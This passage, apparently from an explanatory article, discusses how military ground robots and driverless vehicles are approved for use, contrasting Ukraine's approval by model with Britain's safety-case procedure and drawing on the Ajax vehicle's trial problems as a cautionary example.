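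This suits cheap, remotely controlled robots, but it would be a poor way to approve a heavy truck that drives itself among soldiers and civilians, because the first serious fault could kill several people. Approval by model will also become less informative as Ukraine's robots do more of their own driving, because two robots with the same stock number could behave very differently if they had different software.

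In Britain, a programme has to produce a safety case before soldiers use a vehicle, and a named official, the senior responsible owner, is accountable for the programme. The Ministry of Defence declares initial operating capability when the first unit can use the equipment. Britain does not appear to have taken a self-driving ground vehicle through the whole procedure yet.

Ajax, a crewed armoured vehicle, shows how the procedure can go wrong. Noise and vibration harmed soldiers in trials several years before the ministry declared initial operating capability in November 2025. Within weeks of that declaration, the Army paused use of the vehicle because about 30 soldiers had fallen ill after an exercise. A driverless vehicle has no crew whose illness could reveal a problem, so a comparable warning would have to come from its logs or from the people around it.
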